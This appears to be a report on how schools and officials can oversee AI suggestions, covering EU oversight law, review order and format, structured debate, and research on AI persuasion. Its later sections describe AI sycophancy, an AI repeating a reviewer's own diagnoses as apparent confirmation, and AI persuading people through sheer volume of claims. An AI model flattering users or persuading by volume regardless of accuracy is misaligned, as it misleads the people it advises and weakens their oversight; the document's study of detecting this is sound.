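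Explanations can mislead reviewers, although organisations expect them to help reviewers find mistakes. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments with recommendations from a machine. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. Written reasons misled the trained tutors in a similar way.

The EDPS chose its cases to illustrate failures, so they cannot show how often oversight works. Most concern decisions about individuals, not lesson plans or policy advice. The cases still suggest what to ask before relying on a reviewer, such as whether she can really stop a suggestion and what her manager rewards.

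### When each reviewer relies on another

A second reviewer adds little if each reviewer expects the other to catch the problem. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. A teacher may read a lesson quickly because she knows the head of maths will look at it, and the head of maths may then skim it because the teacher has approved it.

Two experts who each caught 44% of errors, as those in the *EduPanel* experiment did, would together catch about 69% if they worked independently. If each checked less carefully and caught only 25%, together they would catch about 44%, the same as one careful expert. The 69% is optimistic, because errors that are hard for one expert to see are often hard for another.

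Organisations can rely on each other in the same way. IBM designed Watson for Oncology to recommend cancer treatments, and some of its recommendations were unsafe or incorrect. The EDPS explains that the system's providers relied on doctors to catch such errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the recommendations. A software company may expect teachers to check its lessons, while the teachers assume the company has tested them.

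For critical decisions, the EDPS recommends the four-eyes principle, where two people review the case. The second person can either examine the first person's decision or judge the case without seeing it. Judging separately keeps the first opinion from influencing the second, but it takes more work.

If the checker does see the owner's decision, it helps to give the two people different tasks. The teacher can try the fractions rule on several pairs of numbers, and the head of maths can ask which pairs she tried and suggest one that might break the rule. The teacher still makes the final decision, so neither can assume the decision is the other's to make.

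### Advice to an official and decisions about a person

Most legal rules on human oversight concern decisions about individuals, such as a pupil's final mark or a claimant's benefit. They usually don't cover advice to an official about a street or to a teacher about a lesson for the whole class.

The legal category is therefore a poor guide to how much review a suggestion needs. Making a street one-way can affect thousands of people without triggering these rules, while marking one pupil's test may trigger them. A department that debated only the suggestions covered by the law would miss some of its most consequential ones.

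Advice can also be treated as a decision about a person. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score, as the German agency SCHUFA does, can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Ordinary data-protection duties apply whenever a teacher or official enters personal data into a chatbot, even if no decision follows.

### What the EU AI Act requires

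The EU's AI Act allows "high-risk" systems but attaches strict duties to them. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, such as a school or ministry, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

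In education, the Act lists four high-risk uses:

- deciding on admission or assigning people to institutions and programmes
- evaluating learning outcomes
- assessing what level of education someone should receive
- detecting prohibited behaviour during tests.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the limits. The Commission published the guidelines for consultation in May, and they are not legally binding.

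| Use of AI | High-risk under the draft guidelines? |
|---|---|
| Proposing marks that count towards a final grade | Yes |
| Giving feedback that does not count towards a grade | No |
| Recommending a beginner, intermediate or advanced class for a student | Yes |
| Monitoring students for cheating during an exam | Yes |
| Checking homework for plagiarism | No |
| Checking a teacher's exam paper for unclear wording | No, because of an exemption |
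| Analysing trends in education for policymakers | No |

The guidelines give no example of lesson planning. A lesson for a whole class does not evaluate or place any pupil, so a system that suggests one is probably not high-risk. It may be high-risk if it also produces information about individual pupils. The Commission describes a learning assistant that writes a report on each student's progress at the end of every unit. The assistant is high-risk because teachers also use the reports to decide grades, though its feedback alone would not make it so.

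A high-risk system stays in that category even if a teacher approves every result, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from the classification. Systems used for some narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt, unless they profile people. A school that uses a general chatbot to set final marks should take particular care, because Article 25 can give an organisation the provider's duties if it uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose.

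The high-risk duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because technical standards and national arrangements were late. For education and the other stand-alone uses, the starting date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Modulos, a company that sells AI governance software, says systems already on the market stay exempt until someone significantly changes their design. But public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030.

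The Act's rule on staff training also covers systems that are not high-risk, including those that suggest lessons. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to make informed decisions about AI. The July regulation requires them only to take measures that support AI literacy.

### What counts as meaningful human involvement

Under data-protection law, adding a human reviewer to an automated decision can change which rules apply. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) explains that these restrictions also cover decisions that a person rubber-stamps. According to the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which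 summarised its own guidance and that of the European Data Protection Board the same year, reviewers must weigh up and interpret the recommendation and have the authority and competence to go against it.

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. A decision still counts as solely automated if no one was meaningfully involved in making it. If it also has a significant effect on a person, the organisation must provide the safeguards. The ICO's March 2026 draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, lists these as information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result.

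According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, human involvement is meaningful only if the person can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Helping to design the system beforehand does not count.

In one of the ICO's examples, a manager uses a tool that rates job applicants red, amber or green. She has been trained to review every score, but she concentrates on the green applicants and only glances at the red ones. The ICO treats the red applicants' rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked the button to reject them.

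A school that used AI to rank applicants for places would probably face the same problem if staff read only the highest-ranked applications. Reading a sample of the others would not solve it, because the ICO expects a person to be meaningfully involved in the decision about each candidate.

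## Setting what the reviewer sees, and in what order

A reviewer who has the authority to refuse a suggestion may still judge it differently depending on when it appears and what comes with it. Schools and departments can often change both without new software. For example, a teacher can write two lines in a notebook before opening the chatbot, and an official can ask for three options instead of one.

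### Three possible orders

Chatbots usually put the suggestion first. The teacher asks for a lesson on comparing fractions, reads the plan and decides whether to use it.

Alternatively, she can write down her first view before she sees the plan. For a lesson, she might note what pupils should be able to do by the end and the mistake they are most likely to make. An official considering the one-way street might note which option she favours and what figure would change her mind. Sometimes forming a first view is already part of the job, as in the field experiment in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), where teaching assistants received an AI draft of their feedback only after grading the assignment.

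A tool can also hide the suggestion until the reviewer asks for it. This avoids interrupting someone who already knows what to do, and it avoids giving unsolicited advice, which people sometimes resist when it contradicts them.

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make people think before they accept something. Doctors used them before AI researchers did, as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI, set to identify the right ingredient 75% of the time, recommended a swap and gave reasons. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to click to see it, give their own answer first or wait 30 seconds.

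When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants agreed with it 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 48% of the time under the forcing designs. The forcing designs also raised the share of these cases in which participants found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People with no AI found it in 49%, so the designs recovered slightly less than half of the lost accuracy. The researchers found no significant difference among the three designs, and across all the questions, participants did no better with them than without them.

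Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and they were best at resisting wrong advice when using the designs they liked and trusted least. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more from forcing than others did, but liked it less. A school that chooses its tools based on staff preference may therefore choose ones that let more errors through.

### Newer experiments with language models

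Hiding the suggestion behind a button protects people only if they sometimes choose not to press it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked about small details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because the language model they used almost always got these wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

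In one of the experiments, people without AI declined to answer 32% of the questions. People who could ask the AI for advice did so on an average of 5.3 of the six questions and declined 2%. The results were similar in a later experiment where the advice appeared automatically, with people declining 35% of the questions without AI and 1% with it. Paying people for right answers and charging them for wrong ones helped a little. Those who could ask for advice then did so on an average of 4.5 questions and declined 8%.

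In the experiment that measured confidence, access to the AI also raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. The questions were chosen to make the AI fail, so these figures don't show how much harm a normal chatbot does. But they suggest that a review form should offer "I don't know enough to decide" as an answer, and that the reviewer should consider that answer before seeing a fluent suggestion.

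The evidence for having reviewers write down their own view first is mixed. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American doctors written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who gave their own answers first scored 82%, and doctors without AI scored 75%. The three-point difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to detect a gap of that size reliably. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored about nine points higher than those who answered first.

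The AI in that trial was very accurate, and on its own it scored at least as high as either group of doctors. Following its advice was usually right, so doctors who formed their own view first had few AI mistakes to correct. A teacher whose chatbot makes more mistakes has more to gain from forming a view first.

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) found that the best order depends on the time available. The 393 participants played city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water contamination it had caused, in exchange for dropping lawsuits. They read seven documents of uneven quality, including a leaked cost estimate and a birthday interview with the company's founder, and wrote an essay defending their decision. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to documents and judgements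 about which sources to trust.

Given ten minutes, people who had GPT-4o from the start wrote better essays. Those who had it only for the first third of the time averaged 3.8 points, compared with 2.75 for those without it. Given thirty minutes, people who began alone tended to write better essays. Those who received the AI only in the last ten minutes also balanced arguments for and against more evenly than people who never had it. People who had the AI from the start remembered less of the documents than those who worked without it. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking barely varied, so they probably did not notice the effect.

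The doctors in the other trial spent about eleven minutes on each case, which may partly explain why starting without the AI did not help them. An official with ten minutes before a meeting may also do better to start from the AI's summary. If a decision calls for her to form her own view first, her department has to give her the time to do so.

Prompts that appear after the suggestion have a weaker record. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) showed 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, including tidying up a city council's minutes. Three of the plans contained deliberate errors. Some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, others had to say what would happen if a key step changed or failed, some did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

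People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who answered "what if" questions, but not significantly fewer than the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, looking for assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than clicking "Proceed". The two analyses conflict, so the experiment is a poor basis for requiring either prompt. *AI Watchdog* (2026) also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations.

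### Keeping the first view independent

The opinion given first can influence the AI as well as the reviewer. In the diagnosis trial, doctors who went first entered their answers before the AI gave its analysis. Everett and colleagues checked a sample of 29 cases from each order. The AI's analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor who saw all her diagnoses repeated might take this as independent confirmation, although the AI had already read her list.

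The teacher should therefore write down her first view where the chatbot can't read it, then compare it with the plan once the plan arrives. If she hoped pupils would compare fractions such as 2/3 and 3/4, and the worksheet has only fractions with 1 on top, she knows to question the choice of fractions.

A school also needs a record of its reviewers' views from before they saw the AI's suggestion if it wants to count how often they keep a correct first answer when the AI gives a wrong one, as *More Isn't Always Better* does. The drawback of recording a first view is that people tend to favour their own opinions, so a reviewer who has committed to one may dismiss a better idea.

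### A recommendation, rival options or evidence on both sides

When an AI adviser gives one recommendation with reasons, the reviewer is left to accept it or find fault with it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed an alternative called evaluative AI, in which the person supplies the possible answers and the system gives evidence for and against each without necessarily choosing one. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a version for skin cancer images, in which the user picks a possible diagnosis and sees the evidence in the image for and against it.

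Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested this approach on people making decisions. It led to more accurate decisions and less reliance on the AI than a recommendation did, although participants rejected good advice slightly more often. Their system calculated a weight of evidence, which has a standard definition:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the evidence if the idea is true / probability of the evidence if the idea is false)

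Suppose the official thinks the one-way street will reduce collisions. The probability of a month without a collision is 0.9 if she is right and 0.8 if she is wrong. Using natural logarithms, such a month has a weight of about +0.12, so it hardly supports her idea. A month with a collision has a weight of −0.69, so it is much stronger evidence, and it counts against her idea.

A chatbot that lists arguments for and against the scheme does not normally calculate anything like this. It may give five weak points on one side and one decisive point on the other, making the weaker side look stronger. The results of Le and colleagues may therefore not apply to a chatbot, and the official has to judge how much each point matters.

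Evaluative AI also requires the reviewer to reveal her idea, which can lead the chatbot to agree with it. She can reduce this risk by listing her idea among two or three others and asking for the best evidence for and against each, without saying which is hers. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) goes further and proposes that the AI extend the user's own reasoning instead of presenting a separate view. This may help someone who is stuck, but if their first view is mistaken, the AI can make it more convincing.

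Alternatively, the AI can propose several options and make a case for each, which gives the reviewer something to compare even if she had no ideas of her own. Miller still sees a place for single recommendations, for instance when an organisation has to make decisions at scale. A single recommendation is also enough for something like a training-day timetable.

### Why reasons can mislead, and when they help

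People may treat an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent without thinking the explanation through. Buçinca and colleagues argue that studying every explanation takes more effort than people want to spend, so they form a general impression of the system and follow that. A fluent explanation improves the impression whether or not the advice is right. This may be one reason written explanations made the trained tutors in the praise experiment follow wrong labels more often.

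Suppose the chatbot justifies its fractions rule by saying that cutting a cake into more pieces makes each piece smaller. This is true, and most teachers have said something like it, but 2/3 and 3/4 differ in the number of pieces as well as their size. The explanation makes the rule more convincing and hides the case in which it fails. A table applying the rule to five pairs of fractions, with a drawing of each, would show the fault to anyone who looked at the drawings.

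The effort of checking seems to matter most. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the task alone. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier research that explanations help if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting the AI.

The benefit can be large under the right conditions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They got 48.5% right when they saw only the AI's answer and 72.5% when they also saw an explanation written by a language model. With the explanation, they recovered from 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers, up from 27.5%. One likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to test the explanation.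 The one-way street suggestion is harder to check, because the official can't test a claim about other towns by rereading it.

### Confidence, sources and gaps

Showing the AI's confidence did not help in the LSAT experiment. People who saw the AI's probability of being right answered 47.0% of questions correctly, about the same as those who saw only its answer. In the meal experiment, showing a percentage when the AI was unsure made no significant difference either.

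*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls for calibrated uncertainty, meaning that about 80% of the suggestions marked 80% certain turn out to be right. But a lesson plan is rarely right or wrong as a whole, so an 80% rating is of little use to a teacher. A note on which part is doubtful and what would settle it would be more useful, such as "this starter may take 20 minutes if pupils have not used fraction strips before".

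There is better evidence for showing links to sources. In the experiments in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers and more appropriately on correct ones when sources were provided. The researchers presume that broken or worthless links would not have this effect. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports little consensus on how to present evidence alongside AI advice. A sensible starting point is to put each link beside the claim it supports, with the relevant sentence or figure copied out. The official can then check with one click whether collisions fell, instead of searching a list of ten reports.

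An AI adviser should also make its gaps visible. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) describes teaching assistants who reviewed an AI's judgements of student work against a rubric. They easily corrected the AI when it wrongly marked an item as missing, but found it harder to notice when it wrongly marked one as satisfied. The Greek teachers, however, had trouble with an AI mark that was too harsh. This may be because reviewers know what to look for when an item is marked "missing", but not when they see a mark of five. A teacher can likewise check a plan more easily if it lists "not confirmed: pupils have compared fractions before" than if it shows only a row of green ticks.

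The AI's list of gaps is generated text and may leave out the most important one. The information the person gave the AI is a more reliable record. The teacher can keep her request next to the plan and see that she mentioned the pupils' age and the topic, but not last week's lesson or the four pupils who are still learning English. The official can see that she never supplied traffic counts for the neighbouring streets.

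Some systems withhold advice altogether. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) notes that they may do so because the model is unsure, the task is difficult or the advice seems unlikely to help. These reasons call for different responses, so the screen should show which one applies. Otherwise, a teacher may take silence to mean her own plan is fine.

### The same fractions lesson, shown in two ways

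The chatbot's finished plan has a starter, a rule to copy and a worksheet. The teacher can dispute anything on the page, for example by testing the rule on 2/3 and 3/4, cutting the worksheet or shortening the starter. She is less likely to ask why the lesson has a rule at all, because the plan includes no other way to teach the topic. It also has no note that every fraction on the worksheet has 1 on top.

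She could instead ask for two rival plans, each with its assumptions and the best case for it. The result might look like this:

- Plan A teaches a rule: when the top numbers are the same, the fraction with the bigger bottom number is smaller. The case for it is speed. It assumes that pupils will compare only fractions with the same top number this week.
- Plan B has pupils fold and shade paper strips to compare 2/3 with 3/4. The case for it is that pupils can see why the answer is right and use the method on other pairs. It assumes that they can fold a strip into three equal parts and that the lesson lasts an hour.

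The teacher can now dispute the assumptions. Friday's quiz includes 2/3 and 3/4, so Plan A does not prepare the class for it. Her pupils folded uneven thirds last time, so Plan B needs strips with the lines already printed. She can also question the case for either plan, combine them, or reject both in favour of her first idea, which was to start with a number line.

An AI asked for its assumptions may still leave out the one that matters, and it could still get the rule wrong. Both plans may share a fault, or one may be so weak that the other looks good beside it. *AI Watchdog* offers some evidence for the format, describing a study in which splitting data analysis into editable steps and assumptions helped people verify the output. But that result may not apply to lesson planning, and reading two plans doubles the teacher's reading.

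### Choosing an order and a format

For a light check, it is usually enough to show the reviewer one recommendation at the start. For a full review, it is worth having the reviewer form a brief opinion before seeing the recommendation, if there is time. A debate also needs rival options or evidence on both sides. This advice extrapolates from experiments on meals, medical cases and essays, so a school should try an arrangement on a few lessons before requiring it.

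| Order | Format | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion first | One recommendation with reasons that are easy to check | Quick, and can help a reviewer who is short of time | The reviewer has no judgement of her own to compare it with |
| Suggestion first | Two or three options with their assumptions | Shows choices that a finished plan hides | More to read, and the options may share a fault |
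| First view, then suggestion | One recommendation with reasons | Differences from the first view show what to question | Takes longer, and the reviewer may cling to her own idea |
| First view, then suggestion | Evidence for and against several ideas, including the reviewer's | Leaves the decision with the reviewer | She may reject more good advice, and the AI may favour her idea if it knows which is hers |
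| Suggestion on request | One recommendation with reasons | Does not interrupt a reviewer who needs no help | Gives little protection if she asks every time |

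## Running the debate over a suggestion

A debate over a suggestion needs someone to argue for each option, someone to keep order, and one person to decide at the end. Political scientists and management researchers worked out rules for such debates when all the advisers were human, and most of those rules still apply when one adviser is a chatbot.

Suppose a secondary school teaches maths to its 11-year-olds in sets (classes grouped by attainment). An AI adviser suggests replacing the sets with mixed classes from September. The change would affect 180 pupils and be hard to undo mid-year, so the school should debate it before deciding.

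### Multiple advocacy

*The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (George, 1972) proposes a method for American presidents whose advisers disagreed. The leader first makes sure that every serious option has an advocate, brought in from outside the organisation if necessary. Someone then evens out the advocates' resources, so that the option with the most staff or the best data does not win for that reason alone. Finally, the advocates debate in front of the leader, who then decides.

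A custodian runs the process and corrects faults in it before they affect the decision. George gave this job to the president's national security adviser. He said the custodian should not take on roles that conflict with running a fair debate, such as advising on policy, defending existing policies in public or carrying out decisions.

In the school, the head of maths could argue for sets, and a teacher who has taught mixed classes could argue for them. A deputy head who teaches no maths could be the custodian, and the head teacher would decide. If the head of maths has three years of results and the other teacher has none, the deputy should give both the same data a few days before the debate.

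Pfiffner's *Presidential Decision Making* (2005) compares two decisions about Vietnam. In 1954 Eisenhower had his advisers argue in front of him and decided not to send ground troops. In 1965 Johnson discouraged disagreement and escalated the war. The contrast fits George's theory, but two decisions by different presidents, eleven years apart, can't show that the debate made the difference. Pfiffner also describes a looser role, that of an honest broker, who may give an opinion as long as he presents everyone else's fairly. A small school may have to settle for an honest broker, since everyone there probably has a view on maths sets.

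Destler (1972), in *Comment*, objected that George defined the custodian's role carefully but paid little attention to how the custodian would get the leverage to perform it. The deputy head can cut off a colleague who talks too long but may not dare to cut off the head, so the head has to accept the rules before the debate starts. Destler also quoted Theodore Sorensen, an adviser to President Kennedy, who observed that a president choosing between pieces of advice is also choosing between advisers, and hesitates to overrule one whose pride is at stake. The head teacher may be just as reluctant to overrule the head of maths.

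### Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry

Multiple advocacy needs people who already disagree. When everyone likes the suggestion, a group can create disagreement on purpose. A Macmillan textbook defines devil's advocacy as raising counterarguments, even insincere ones, to test an idea. In dialectical inquiry, the group also proposes a different solution.

In devil's advocacy, one person presents the suggestion and another attacks its assumptions and evidence. The presenter answers the objections or changes the suggestion, and the group then decides. In dialectical inquiry, the group lists the assumptions behind the suggested plan, reverses the important ones and builds a second plan on the reversed assumptions. Supporters of each plan then debate, and the group chooses one plan or combines the two.

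The AI's plan for mixed classes assumes that a teacher can set suitable work for the whole range of pupils in one room. A devil's advocate would ask for evidence that this school's teachers can. Someone using dialectical inquiry would assume that they can't and look for the best plan in that case. That plan might be to keep the sets but retest pupils every term, so that nobody stays in the wrong set for long.

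Researchers have compared both methods with the expert approach, in which leaders decide on the basis of analyses and proposals from specialist staff. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, an experiment from 1984, already described the earlier results as conflicting. Later experiments did not settle the matter:

- *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) used a business game with final-year business students and experienced managers. Dialectical inquiry left the simulated companies in a better long-term position than devil's advocacy or seeking consensus did, and participants were more satisfied with it.
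- Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision making*, found the reverse with a case problem. Groups using devil's advocacy considered more solutions and recommended a better one than groups using dialectical inquiry or the expert approach.

Valacich and Schwenk also report that past research found both methods better than an expert approach without conflict. This supports using one of them but doesn't show which to prefer. Devil's advocacy takes less preparation. Dialectical inquiry is better suited to a case like the maths sets, because a school that rejects the AI's plan still needs another way to teach the 180 pupils. Disagreement does not guarantee good results, though. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (2018), which combined data from 78 articles, notes that four decades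 of research on disagreement about company strategy produced no consistent findings.

Real disagreement appears to work better than acted disagreement. In a 2002 experiment, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option, and in others one member disagreed. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to keep groups from seeking mainly information that supported what they already preferred.

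*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that human devil's advocates argue without authenticity and risk losing the group's acceptance. A group can also get used to a devil's advocate, which is a risk for a school that appoints the same sceptic every month. A footnote in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* refers to an account of how devil's advocates in American policy on Vietnam became "domesticated", so that their dissent was routine and no longer threatened the plan.

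Groups also tend to spend most of their discussion on information that everyone already has, according to an analysis of 72 studies with 4,795 groups, summarised in *How to improve group decision making* (Jarrett, 2009). So if the teacher of the lowest set knows that six of her pupils joined it only because they missed the placement test, the chair has to make sure she mentions it.

### Deliberation between one person and an AI

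An official working alone can still argue with the AI adviser. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024) describes a structured way to do this. The person states a judgement and the reasons for it. The AI identifies where its view differs, and the two discuss those differences. Either can change position, and the person makes the decision.

The researchers tried this with graduate admissions. Their results suggested that it could make decisions more accurate and help people rely on the AI more appropriately, but they called the study exploratory.

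The method keeps the discussion on specific disagreements. For example, the head teacher might learn that she and the AI agree about the pupils but disagree about how much preparation the teachers would need, which she can settle by asking them. If she only asked the chatbot to "tell me more about mixed classes", she might receive another page in favour of them.

The weakness of such a debate is that the AI is supposed to change its suggestion along the way, and it may do so only because it has given in to the person. That change is worthless, unlike one made because the person supplied a missing fact, such as the number of teachers who have never taught a mixed class.

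### A language model as devil's advocate

A chatbot can play devil's advocate, a role that makes people unpopular. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this with 350 people in 120 groups, most with three members. The groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years.

Each participant first made a prediction alone and then saw one from RiskComp, a simple statistical program. The group discussed the case in a text chat, members could change their predictions, and the majority decided. The researchers had trained RiskComp on data that left out Black defendants with few previous crimes. In the study's cases, its predictions were correct for 37.5% of these defendants and 62.5% of the others.

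In most groups, a language model (GPT-3.5) joined the chat as a devil's advocate, arguing against either RiskComp's prediction or the group's initial majority view. In some of these groups, it posted three short criticisms at the start and nothing more. In others, it replied whenever someone defended the position it was meant to challenge.

Only one of the four versions, the one that argued against RiskComp and kept replying, made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no devil's advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or roughly seven percentage points on cases that groups get right 60% of the time. The evidence is weak, because the plausible range runs from almost nothing (0.002) to twice that gain (0.269). The improvement came mainly from ordinary cases. The researchers found no reliable improvement on the defendants missing from RiskComp's training data, where groups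 most needed protection.

The groups that made the most accurate decisions rated their own performance lowest. They also rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8 out of 5, while groups without a devil's advocate rated it at 4.4. Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument made people uncomfortable. A school that judges its debates by how pleasant they were might therefore drop the format that leads to the most accurate decisions.

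Having the AI argue against the majority had no clear effect on accuracy. With the version that kept replying, it also led to shorter discussions than having the AI argue against RiskComp. The AI should therefore criticise the suggestion rather than the people discussing it. Someone also needs to be ready to stop the AI, because in some groups it repeated the same point until people ignored it, and in others it kept asking about information nobody had.

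Current models are far stronger than GPT-3.5 and would probably repeat themselves less. They would also be more persuasive, and the people in this experiment were not experts who could easily tell a good objection from a bad one.

### Two AI systems before a human judge

A reviewer can also have two AI systems argue with each other. She assigns each a side, and each makes an opening case, replies to the other and gives a short closing statement. The reviewer then judges the debate. The idea is that an expert opponent will point out a false claim that she would have missed.

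*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about stories. Two AI debaters with access to the story argued for different answers. The judge could not read the story and saw only their arguments, with quotations that a program had checked against the text. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate.

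Those conditions favoured the judge, because one of the two answers was right, the story contained the evidence for it, and the judge knew which quotations were real. The school has no such text to settle whether mixed classes will work. Both debaters may also leave out the same thing, particularly if they run on the same model. If neither knows that two maths teachers are leaving in the summer, neither will mention it.

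The school can copy some of those conditions. The deputy head can require a source for each claim and open every source herself. She can limit both sides to the same number of words and claims, and label them "A" and "B" so that nobody knows which side the AI first recommended. She should run the debate again with the speaking order reversed, in case the judge prefers whoever speaks last.

### Sycophancy and the swap test

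With any of these methods, the AI may go along with whatever the reviewer appears to want. Two politicians' offices received opposite readings of the same evidence, and each reading looked neutral. To detect this, Helming and Marsh recommend a swap test in *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, their guidelines for AlgorithmWatch. The reviewer asks a similar question with a different stated concern or audience and checks whether the recommendation or the priorities change materially.

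For the maths sets, the deputy head could write one question containing the number of pupils, the number of teachers and last year's results. She could then make three copies, ending one with "I am inclined to keep the sets" and another with "I am inclined to move to mixed classes", and leaving the third neutral. She would open a new chat for every run and turn off any memory feature, so that one answer can't affect the next.

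Running each copy once is not enough, because the AI can give different answers to the same question. Suppose she runs the two leaning copies five times each. The AI recommends mixed classes all five times when she leans towards them and only once when she leans towards sets. If her stated preference made no difference, six recommendations for mixed classes in ten runs would split five to one in this direction about once in 42 times. She should conclude that the AI is probably following her preference, and use the neutral copy for the debate.

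She should also compare the reasons given in the two answers. The AI may make the same recommendation in both but list teachers' workload first in one and treat it as a minor point in the other.

The test works only if she changes a detail that should not affect the recommendation. If she adds that the school can't afford any training, the recommendation ought to change, because the cost of mixed classes includes training. Passing the test also does not make the suggestion right, since an AI that recommends mixed classes in all ten runs may be repeating the same mistake.

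Helming and Marsh suggest a similar check for bias against sources, in which the reviewer submits the same text under different names. The deputy head could paste in the argument for sets once as the work of the head of maths, who is known to dislike mixed classes, and once with no name. They also warn that when several people consult chatbots and get similar answers, the similarity reflects shared influence, not consensus. If the head, the deputy and the head of maths all ask a chatbot the night before, their agreement in the morning is much weaker evidence than it seems.

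An AI can give in during a debate as well as at the start. When it drops a claim, the chair should ask what new fact, or what error in its reasoning, led to the change. She can also challenge a claim that the group has already confirmed from a source. If the AI abandons that one too, its other concessions are little evidence that those claims were wrong.

### When the AI argues better than the reviewer

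An AI that does not yield may instead be too persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, totalling 18,978 conversations, that compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without knowing which, and rated it again. The researchers measured how much further these discussions moved participants' views than a chat unrelated to politics did.

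| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the next experiment, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. In separate comparisons for each experiment, the AI led the debaters by 6.0 points before this coaching and 4.1 after it. No one in either experiment had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

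The AI's advantage came mainly from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation.

Persuasion depended more on the number of claims than on their accuracy. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had made things up.

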